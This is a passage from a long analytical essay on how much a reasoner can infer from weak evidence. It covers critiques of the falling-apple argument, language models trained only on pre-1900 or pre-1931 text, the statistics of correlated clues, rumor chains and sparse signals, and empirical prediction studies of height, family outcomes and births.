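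He also accepts that a bit tells nobody anything about a quantity with which it has no correlation. Fifteen years later titotal, a pseudonymous writer with a doctorate in computational physics, attacked the apple passage on this point. titotal takes it to mean that three frames of an apple would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. Two frames of a slightly turning apple might show that it is a solid object in three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first contains little that the first twenty didn't. The same happens in the story, where the aliens' fourth picture adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly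 as expected.

titotal's main objection is that the webcam can't detect the attraction between masses at all. Two apples weighing 100 grams each, half a meter apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds that would move each of them by roughly a nanometer. (titotal's own figure is about a tenth of this, but the difference doesn't matter, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force.) When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

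The webcam video shows that things accelerate downward, but many theories would explain that. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the room might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object off-screen about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, and even a reasoner who guessed that such an object existed couldn't tell from the video how gravity weakens with distance.

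One reader replied that everyday observations would fit Newton's theory and Einstein's equally well for someone who already had Newton's inverse-square formula, so that person would have no evidence against keeping both. Einstein's equations are also short for anyone used to curved geometry. titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory. The reader responded that the easiest law to compute need not be the simplest to state.

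Other readers thought the light in the picture was more informative than the apple's fall. A reasoner might work out how light behaves from the shadows, the colors and the water drops on the apple, and get from there to electromagnetism and eventually relativity. titotal replied that an ordinary camera records only three color values at each point, far too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

A third group objected that a complete hypothesis has to explain the pixels, so it must describe a camera, a planet and an apple as well as the laws of physics. One reader thought this description would be much longer than the laws. If so, a reasoner looking for the shortest complete hypothesis might choose a stranger law that allows a simpler description of the camera.

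### Listing a theory and confirming it

Much of this dispute disappears once we separate listing a theory from confirming it. A program that printed every possible equation in order of length would eventually print Einstein's without any observations. To confirm the theory, a reasoner needs an observation that is more probable if Einstein is right than if Newton is. Over a one-meter fall, the two theories' predictions differ by about a nanometer. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to many decimal places, and three million frames of a falling apple would be no more help than three in choosing between them.

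"Under direct consideration" means something between the two. Suppose each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. If general relativity took five more bits to state than Newton's theory, it would start out 1/32 as probable, and a careful reasoner would keep it in mind. If it took a hundred extra bits, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable, and seeing the apple fall wouldn't change that. Nobody has settled how many bits it takes, and the count depends on the language the reasoner uses to write its theories. titotal seems right that the frames couldn't give anyone good reason to believe general relativity, but he hasn't shown that a superintelligence wouldn't think of it.

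Einstein's theory gained acceptance in stages. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) recounts that the theory gave the right value for an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, with nothing adjusted to fit. Astronomers had known about the drift for decades, so physicists also wanted a prediction of something new. The theory predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gave, and observers set out to check this during the 1919 eclipse.

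AI can already help add new theories to the list of candidates. On November 25, 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page paper proposing an approach to quantum gravity developed with extensive use of GPT-6 Astra. IO+ reports that the approach reproduces the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. Physicists already had both results. Several other candidate theories of quantum gravity exist, and Science 2.0 points out that physicists lack the experimental evidence to choose among them.

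A forecaster may predict well without having learned any underlying theory. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI model to predict the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned Newton's laws. They concluded that it hadn't. This may not matter for predicting orbits, but it matters a great deal for predicting anything else.

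### Models that have read only old texts

A library is a more realistic starting point than three frames of video. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI on everything people had written up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that existing systems didn't produce new hypotheses of that caliber (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, 2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) also proposes judging AI by whether it can rediscover known breakthroughs.

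The 1911 test is much easier than the apple case, because a model's training data up to 1911 could include two of Einstein's earlier ideas. He published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he published the idea that someone inside a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but wouldn't find the assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data, and astronomers had blamed the drift in Mercury's orbit on a hidden planet. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have added a planet too. But Einstein also had a conflict between theories to work on. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity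 allows no signal to travel faster than light, and a reasoner could notice that conflict without any new data.

Michael Hla has tried a version of the experiment with an earlier cutoff. He trained a model with about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. He then trained it further on physics texts and rewarded it for reasoning about experiments that contradict 19th-century physics. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model is given evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to explain why that physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

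A score like that is hard to interpret as a measure of discovery. Someone who knows how physics developed chose the experiments, so the model didn't have to work out which of thousands of observations deserved attention. The rewards may also give hints, because they can steer a model toward the kind of answer a modern reader recognizes as right.

The larger talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, mention Hassabis's question but don't report an attempt to answer it. They gave the model a few examples of programs in Python, a language created decades after its cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. The only programs it got right were one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting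 each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. They also found that models of this kind improve at the task slowly but steadily as they get larger.

They also measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. A model that could partly predict the near future would produce a curve like this, but so would old texts that contain later material.

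Such leakage is hard to prevent. A library may give a modern book the wrong date, or an old book may have a new introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing phrases that looked too modern, but an earlier version of talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter model could give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, points out a further modern influence on the conversational version. Its makers used one modern Claude model to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it.

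*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage in another historical model, TypewriterLM, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. The check is sensible, but it could miss the leak that would matter most for Hassabis's test. A model might fail every question about the wars and elections of the 1920s even though its training data included a misdated page on curved space.

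According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), researchers can't simply test a much stronger modern model by telling it to forget everything after 1911, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, particularly when its connection to the question is only indirect. They therefore have to train a model from scratch on old text, which is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Bad scans make the shortage worse. In their experiments, text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions gave for the same amount of computing, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

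A small historical model may fail to discover relativity because it can't reason well enough about physics of any period. A fairer test would compare it with a modern model of the same size, as Levine and colleagues did for general abilities. If the modern model can't derive general relativity even when given Einstein's assumptions, the historical model's failure is little evidence about what a much stronger reasoner could do with the same library.

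## When weak evidence adds up and when it does not

Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence, depending on how they relate to the question and to one another. Mathematicians have solved several simple cases exactly. Some of the limits they found can be overcome with more data or a better method, but others apply to any reasoner.

### Independent clues

Independent clues are the easiest case because their weights add. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper made public long after his death, gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. By Turing's figures, two-thirds of people who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of people who die of something else, so the likelihood ratio for this clue is 2.67. The ratios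 for the father and the bedroom are 2.4 and 10. Multiplying the three gives 64, or six bits. This raises Turing's starting odds of heart failure from 1 to 4 to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

The same calculation works for much weaker clues. Raising a claim's odds from one in a million to 99 to 1 means multiplying them by 99 million, which takes about 26.6 bits of evidence. The 51/49 clue supplies about 0.00115 bits on average when the claim is true, so a reasoner needs about 23,000 such clues. About 11,730 of them will appear and 11,270 won't. Each absence cancels one appearance, so all the evidence comes from the remaining 460 appearances.

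That surplus varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 150, so 23,000 clues fall short of 99 to 1 about half the time. Reaching that ratio in 98% of cases takes about 44,000 clues. A claim that starts out a thousand times less likely, at one in a billion instead of one in a million, needs only about 32,000 clues on average instead of 23,000.

Turing assumes that his three clues are independent among people who died of heart failure, and also among people who didn't. This is probably false. Someone too ill to climb stairs is likely to sleep on the ground floor and also to die in bed, so those two clues partly overlap, and six bits is too high a total for the three.

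Clues can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private, and the claim is that the coins landed differently. Either result alone leaves the claim at 50%, but the two together settle it. If clues are independent given the answer, they can't supply more information together than the sum of what they supply alone. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, give an equivalent example to show why this familiar rule needs independence. The coin results aren't independent given the answer, because once you know that the coins landed differently, you can work out either result from the other.

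### Errors that clues share

Suppose N people estimate the length of a bridge. They are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent estimates. If r is zero, this is simply N. If r is above zero, it can never exceed 1/r, however many people take part. Averaging shrinks the errors peculiar to each person but not the error they have in common, which might come from a faulty tape measure that they all used.

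| Correlation between errors | 100 estimates are worth | 1,000 are worth | 23,000 are worth | A million are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 23,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 958 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99.6 | 99.99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.01, the 23,000 clues that should have made a one-in-a-million claim nearly certain provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would. They supply about 0.12 bits on average instead of 26.6, which raises the claim's probability to about 1.08 in a million. Even this small correlation matters because the shared error typically shifts the percentage of clues that appear by five points, and the reasoner is looking for a two-point difference.

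Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for sources with jointly normal errors and found that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low." This is probably the best mathematical argument for ignoring large amounts of weak evidence, because real clues are seldom fully independent. Checking only two clues against each other, someone would need around 40,000 cases to tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero. The correlation is easier to detect in totals. If every pair of clues had that correlation, the number that appear would vary about 15 times as much across repeated batches of 23,000 clues as it would if they were independent.

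Shared error limits how much weak evidence can add up, but a reasoner can sometimes get past that limit by measuring the error separately. NASA's Kepler space telescope watched 150,000 stars for the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of one. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that the noise in the measurements often had the same pattern for stars light-years apart. The stars couldn't have affected one another, so the pattern had to come from the telescope.

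Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015), in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, remove this noise by predicting each star's measured brightness from many other stars and subtracting the prediction. Call the measured brightness Y, the star's own brightness Q and the measurements of the other stars X. The estimate of Q is

Y − E[Y | X]

where E[Y | X] is the best prediction of Y from X. The other stars contain no information about Q, so the prediction picks up only the telescope's error. If X predicts that error perfectly, the subtraction recovers Q exactly, apart from its average level. Otherwise, the expected squared mistake equals the variance of whatever part of the error X leaves unpredictable. Schölkopf and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the mistake shrinks to zero as the number of other stars grows.

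The other stars become relevant to whether this star has a planet only once the astronomer has the noisy measurement, much as the second coin became relevant once the first was known.

The gain can be large. Suppose the reasoner with 23,000 clues finds another 9,800 observations that contain the shared error to the same degree but have nothing to do with the claim. These are enough to remove 99% of the shared error's variance. The ceiling on the clues' combined worth rises from 100 independent clues to 10,000, and the 23,000 clues are now worth about 7,000 independent ones, or eight bits.

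If the extra observations contain information about the claim, the subtraction removes some of the evidence along with the error. Sometimes no suitable observations exist. If 23,000 people repeat a story from one newspaper, nothing in their accounts distinguishes the newspaper's mistakes from the truth, and even a brilliant reader would need another source.

The formula with a single r describes a bad case, in which the shared error pushes every clue the same way the truth would. If half the clues rise and half fall when a claim is true, an error that raises all of them equally cancels out.

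Neuroscientists disagree about which case describes the brain. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs, from recordings of hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, that shared noise limits how much the neurons can convey about the direction of a moving pattern. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analyzed between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons in each of five mice as they viewed striped patterns tilted at 43 to 47 degrees. Information about the tilt grew more slowly than the number of neurons, but they found no ceiling. In one mouse, ten times as many neurons would provide about 3.3 times as much information. Much of the shared noise changed the neurons' activity in a different pattern than a change of tilt did, so it didn't hide the tilt completely. The absence of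 a ceiling is extrapolated from about 20,000 neurons, but within that range the result is far from the formula's bad case.

### How quickly a chain loses information

Players in the telephone game can't pass on more about the original message than they received, which is an example of the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) describes stricter versions, in which passing through a noisy link always loses some information, and calculates how much.

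Suppose a yes-or-no rumor passes through five people. Each person repeats what they heard 65% of the time and says the opposite 35% of the time, so the correlation between what goes in and what comes out is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. Correlations multiply along a chain of this kind, so after five people the correlation with the original is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243.

The last version matches the original 50.12% of the time. For someone who started at 50%, the first person's version supplies 0.066 bits, and the fifth person's supplies about four millionths of a bit. For comparison, the 51/49 clue has a correlation of 0.02 with its claim and a mutual information of about 0.0003 bits. For clues this weak, mutual information is about a quarter of the average weight they supply when the claim is true. It would take about 1.6 million separate five-person chains to raise a one-in-a-million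 claim to odds of 99 to 1.

Intelligence can't overcome the data-processing inequality, but a reasoner may be able to avoid the chain. An investigator who finds the person who started the rumor doesn't need the other five people. The inequality limits the information that reaches the end of a chain, but a reader may be unable to use all of it. Translating a letter adds no information about its author, but it helps a reader who doesn't know the original language. So a more capable reasoner can extract more of the information that reaches the end.

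### When branches make up for noisy links

Rumors also spread from one person to many. Suppose each person tells b others, who each tell b more, and so on for n rounds. Each link is as noisy as before, with a correlation of λ between the version heard and the version passed on. An investigator can question everyone in the last round but nobody earlier. A single person's version becomes worthless as n grows, but the investigator can ask bⁿ people.

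The investigator can recover the original when

b × λ² > 1

and can't when b × λ² is 1 or less. To recover it here means to guess right more than half the time, by a margin that doesn't shrink to nothing as the rounds continue. Mossel, in *Survey*, presents this result for yes-or-no messages in which both kinds of mistake are equally likely. The value b × λ² = 1 is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after two mathematicians who identified it in 1966. At a link correlation of 0.3, λ² is 0.09, and 1/0.09 is about 11.1, so each person has to tell at least 12 others.

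Evans and colleagues give a bound that explains why too few branches fail. Each person in the last round supplies at most λ²ⁿ bits about the original, and the whole round supplies no more than the sum of these amounts, even though many of its members heard the rumor through the same people. With bⁿ people, the total is at most

bⁿ × λ²ⁿ = (bλ²)ⁿ

which shrinks toward zero as n grows if bλ² is below 1. With five branches and five rounds, for example, 3,125 people together supply at most 0.018 bits.

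Above the threshold, the investigator can simply count the yeses and noes. The table gives the correlation between that count and the original message when each link has a correlation of 0.3.

| People each person tells | b × λ² | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
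| 12 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 2.16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With 12 branches the correlation settles at about 0.28, which lets the investigator guess right roughly 60% of the time, while with 11 it keeps falling toward zero. But after five rounds the two are hardly different, and even five branches do far better than a single chain. The threshold describes the long run, which may take an absurd number of people to reach. With 12 branches, the tenth round alone has 62 billion. For the short chains that connect most facts to most questions, the number of branches matters, but whether it is just above or just below the threshold matters little.

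*Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (Mossel, Sly and Sohn, 2022) describes the threshold as a "trade off between noise and duplication." The dispute over weak links is about the same trade-off. People who dismiss distant facts emphasize that every step adds noise, while people who think a reasoner can use them in bulk emphasize that one cause leaves traces in many places. For a rumor of this kind, b × λ² determines which of them is right in the long run. Duplication also made up for noise in the copied strings, whose average stayed accurate while each string drifted.

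The result also means that whether the rumor survives depends on how it spread, not on how intelligent the investigator is. For these yes-or-no messages, Mossel points out, a simple majority vote has the same threshold as the best possible method. A better method may guess right somewhat more often above the threshold, but below it nobody can recover the original from a distant round.

Using a cleverer method than counting matters more when the message has more possible values. Suppose the rumor names one of several suspects, and each person who gets it wrong is equally likely to name any of the others. Mossel and colleagues prove that with three or four suspects, there is still no method that works below the threshold, provided there are enough branches. With five or more, some rumors below the threshold can be recovered, though not by simply counting the names.

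Huang and Mossel (2025) show in *Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* that below the threshold, any method that examines groups of endpoints and adds up the results fails unless the size of the groups grows as a power of the total number of endpoints. Yet a procedure called belief propagation makes the best possible use of the endpoints, and its running time grows only in proportion to their number. It works backward, using what people in the last round heard to estimate what each person in the previous round heard, and repeats this for each earlier round. Huang and Mossel compare it to a neural network with one layer for each round, and their result suggests that a network with far fewer layers would fail.

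So in some cases a patient reasoner, working back one step at a time, finds an answer that counting misses. But the reasoner has to know who told whom, which an investigator often won't. The advantage is also fragile. Most evidence about the world is very noisy, and Mossel and colleagues note an earlier result that the threshold applies again, for any number of suspects, if recovery has to work even when the investigator's own observations of the last round are very noisy.

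### Knowing that some clues are useful but not which

All these calculations assume that the reasoner knows which facts are clues. Someone who thinks any fact might be relevant has a great many facts to consider, nearly all of them useless for the question.

The statistician John Tukey told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was delighted that 11 gave significant results at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising, and called this "higher criticism."

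Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed the idea for cases in which useful clues are both rare and weak. Readings from useless clues vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, while readings from useful clues vary around some higher value, μ. In one simulation they used a million clues, of which 1,000 were useful, with μ at about 2.04. Most readings above 2.04 come from useless clues, because about 21,000 of those exceed it by luck, along with only 500 of the useful ones.

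The best place to look is among readings twice as high. About 23 in a million useless clues have readings above 4.07. If 1,000 of the million clues are useful, about 21 of those do too, for a total of 44. Chance would very rarely produce 44 when the expected number is 23, so the reasoner can be confident that some of the clues are useful. But only about half of the 44 are useful, and the reasoner can't tell from the readings which ones.

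Donoho and Jin's method checks every cutoff in this way and picks the one with the most surprising excess. To describe when any method can succeed, they write the proportion of useful clues as N^(−β), so that a larger β means rarer clues, and set μ = √(2s ln N), so that a larger s means stronger ones. For β between 1/2 and 1, the boundary is

s = β − 1/2, if β is at most 3/4

s = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is more than 3/4.

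As the number of clues grows, the chance of error goes to zero if s is above the boundary, but if s is below it, even the best test eventually does no better than guessing. Ingster derived the boundary first and Jin found it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021). Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary and doesn't require knowing in advance how rare or strong the useful clues are.

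Picking out the individual useful clues is harder, and requires s to exceed β. Between the two limits, a reasoner can tell that useful clues exist but can't reliably say which they are. For a million clues, the formulas give these values of μ:

| Useful clues in a million | μ needed to tell that some are useful | μ needed to tell which |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

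The formulas become exact only as the number of clues grows without limit, and a million isn't always enough. Donoho and Jin calculated that in one case slightly above the boundary, even with ten billion clues, the excess would be smaller than what chance typically produces. So in practice, useful clues have to be rather stronger than the middle column suggests.

Two obvious strategies do worse than higher criticism. Looking only for the strongest single clues misses cases in which the useful clues are weak but fairly numerous (β below 3/4). Combining the evidence from every clue with Fisher's method, a standard formula, fails whenever β is above 1/2, because the noise from the useless clues hides the evidence from the useful ones. For a million clues, β above 1/2 means fewer than 1,000 useful ones. So collecting every fact and weighting them all equally is a poor way to use weak evidence,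 even for a reasoner that can read everything.

Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, applied the method to the activity of 3,571 genes in 38 patients with one of two types of leukemia. They found a pattern that randomly reshuffled data matched only about 1% of the time, which suggests that at least some genes differ between the two types.

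Someone who wants only a forecast may not need to know which clues are useful. The same review shows that when useful clues are rare and weak, the best forecasting rule can include mostly useless ones. Suppose a forecaster in the million-clue example keeps every clue whose reading in past cases exceeds some cutoff, and weights the kept clues equally. The best cutoff is about 3.1, which keeps about 1,100 clues, only about 144 of them useful. A cutoff of 4.8 would keep about four clues, most of them useful, but would separate the possible outcomes only about a third as well.

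Too few past cases can still make the task hopeless. Donoho and Jin's review describes a second boundary, set by how the number of past cases compares with the number of clues. Below it, any rule learned from those cases ends up no better than a coin toss. As with overfitting, more computing power wouldn't help.

The conditions that favor each side are:

| | Weak evidence adds up | Weak evidence stays negligible |
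|---|---|---|
| Errors | Independent, or measurable separately | Shared, and indistinguishable from the truth |
| Chains | Short, or with a way around the noisy links | Long and noisy, with no other source |
| Branches | b × λ² above 1 | b × λ² below 1, with a yes-or-no message and many rounds |
| Useful clues | Common or strong enough to show up as an excess | So rare and weak that chance hides them |
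| Past cases | Enough to learn which clues deserve weight | Too few for the number of clues |

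## Predicting outcomes and identifying people from many small clues

People in several fields have tried to combine thousands of small clues, with very different results. Geneticists can predict a good part of the variation in people's height from DNA differences that mostly change it by less than a millimeter each. Social scientists had nearly 13,000 facts about each of several thousand families but could hardly predict how those families would be doing six years later. AI models can now identify the people behind many anonymous accounts from details that few people would think to hide.

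### Height from thousands of genetic variants

Twin studies attribute about 80% of the variation in height to genes, but each common genetic variant (a place in the genome where people differ by one letter of DNA) has only a small effect. The first three large searches covered more than 50,000 people in total and found 54 regions linked to height, which together explained only about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. A 2010 study of over 180,000 people found 180 regions, which explain about 10% of the variation, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*.

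Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies with up to 5.4 million people in total. They tested about 1.4 million variants and counted one as linked to height only if chance would produce a link that strong less than once in 20 million tries. After they removed variants that duplicated a nearby variant's link, 12,111 variants remained.

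A prediction from these variants is just a long sum. Everyone inherits one copy of each stretch of DNA from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two copies of the version that goes with greater height. The score is

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂₁₁₁x₁₂₁₁₁

where x is the number of copies a person has of each variant and β is the estimated effect of one copy. Among people of European ancestry who weren't in the original sample, the score accounted for 40% of the variation in height, after adjusting for age and sex. That averages 0.0033% per variant, which is a correlation with height of about 0.006. If the two versions of a variant are equally common, each copy of the taller one adds about half a millimeter.

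The early studies found so little because the links are this weak. A cue with a correlation of 0.006 starts to improve a forecast only with about 30,000 past cases, by the rule of thumb for overfitting. A study needs about 900,000 people to give a variant of average strength an even chance of passing the strict test.

Accuracy rose to 45% when the researchers used about 1.1 million variants, most of which had failed the test. This fits Donoho and Jin's result that the best forecasting rule can include mostly useless clues. The regions around the 12,111 variants make up about 21% of the genome, but in people of European ancestry they contain practically all the effect of common variants on height. When Yengo and colleagues repeated the calculation with a random set of similar variants, the surrounding regions contained about 27% of the effect, roughly in proportion to their size. So a very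 large number of variants each have a small effect on height, but most of the genome seems to add little or nothing.

Shared error could have produced some of these links. If people in one part of a country are taller because they eat better, every variant that happens to be common there will look like a variant for height. Comparing siblings is a good check because they have the same ancestry, usually grow up eating the same food, and inherit one of each parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA almost at random. The score still explained about a third of the variation in height between siblings.

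Even so, accounting for 45% of the variation leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. Heights of adults of the same sex have a standard deviation of about 6.5 centimeters, and the score reduces the typical error to about 4.8. The average height of a person's two parents predicts height about as well as the score's million genetic variants, accounting for 44% of the variation. The variants still add information, because the parents' heights can't explain why one sister is taller than another. Using both accounted for 55% of the variation.

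In people of other ancestries, the 12,111 variants accounted for only 10–20% of the variation in height, with the lowest figures in people of African ancestry. Yengo and colleagues estimate that two factors explain up to about 84% of the loss of accuracy between people of European and African ancestry. The first is that a variant in the score is often only a marker that lies near the DNA difference affecting height. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so the marker and the cause are usually inherited together, but how reliably depends on a population's history. If their correlation is 0.9 in one population and 0.5 in another, the marker captures 81% of the cause's effect on the variation in the first and 25% in the second. The second factor is that a variant common in one population may be rare in another, where it explains less of the variation. The estimated effects were similar across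 groups, so the main reason doesn't seem to be that different genes affect height in different populations.

About three-quarters of the people in the study were of mainly European ancestry, so the markers and their weights work best for Europeans. Adding 1.5 million more Europeans to a sample of 2.5 million improved predictions for people of African and East Asian ancestry by less than 1.3 percentage points. Adding about a million people of other ancestries then improved accuracy across groups by more than 3.4 points. Like a week's ice-cream sales, a genetic marker can be stronger evidence in some contexts than in others.

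### Thousands of facts about families

The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents, children and teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest built on these data. Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether it was struggling to pay for basics. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and submitted predictions for the rest.

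The organizers scored the 160 submissions by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. Guessing the average for everyone scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11% compared with guessing the average. A model with four variables did nearly as well as the best submissions and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

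For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The submissions shared most of their error, so averaging them helped very little. Sara McLanahan, who helped run the contest, thought that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables (Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs* (2020)).

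The contest was a poor test of whether weak links add up in human lives. The teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from, so a cue needed a correlation of at least 0.02 with an outcome to be worth adding. The average genetic variant linked to height has a correlation with height about a quarter that size. The data could have contained thousands of useful links that weak, and no team could have learned how to weight them.

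Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error in such forecasts into two parts. Suppose we group together all children with identical records. Then

expected squared error = variation within groups + squared error in estimating each group's average

where both terms on the right are averages over all children. They call the first term irreducible error, because no method can reduce it using the same facts, and the second learning error. More children reduce only the learning error. More facts reduce the irreducible error, because they split the children into finer groups, but they can increase the learning error, because each group then contains fewer children. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible groups, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model limited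 to 1,000 facts and their pairwise combinations would have 500,500 weights to estimate.

To find out where the irreducible error came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the winning model predicted. One girl's father died between the last survey and the measurement of the outcomes, and she effectively lost her mother to depression. A boy predicted to average 3.15 out of 4 got 1.75 because he was attending an online school from the basement that term and playing video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. Another girl did better than expected, perhaps because an elderly neighbor had got her ready for school every morning when she was small.

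These stories are easier to tell afterward than beforehand, since other children lose a parent and keep their grades. But if the families are right, their stories support universal relevance rather well, because a neighbor's habits and the room where a computer stands can both bear on a child's grades. Such facts matter in one life but seldom recur in the same form in others, so a forecaster has no past cases from which to learn how much weight to give them.

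The six outcomes in the contest might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Outcomes* by testing 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Height at age 15 was among the easiest outcomes to predict, with an R² of 0.62, but the child's sex and height at age nine were enough to predict it equally well.

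Cantrell and colleagues used only half of the families, keeping the rest for a later check, and none of their models selected more than 50 variables. So their results show that a few dozen facts add little to the best one, but not how much thousands of weaker facts could add with data from more families.

### Four million people to learn from

A Dutch contest removed the shortage of past cases. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried in 2024 to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some could use government registers of income, jobs, schooling, housing and family ties for the whole population, with about four million people to learn from. They also had a survey whose training set included known outcomes for only 987 people, but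 it asked whether they intended to have a child.

Sivak and colleagues scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child without including many who don't. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common among the survey respondents, which makes a high score easier to get, but the survey model still did at least as well as the register model after a correction for this. A model that used only the question about intentions scored 0.64.

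So the answers to one good question, from fewer than a thousand people, predicted the outcome better than the official records of four million. The register model improved little after the first 100,000 people, and a language model trained on people's life histories did slightly worse than a more conventional method.

The registers were still useful. A simple model based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored only 0.19 on the register data. Some of the improvement to 0.59 probably came from several teams tuning the probability cutoff for predicting a birth, while the simple model used a fixed cutoff of one half. Better evidence is that adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available, which suggests that the records contained information missing from people's stated intentions.

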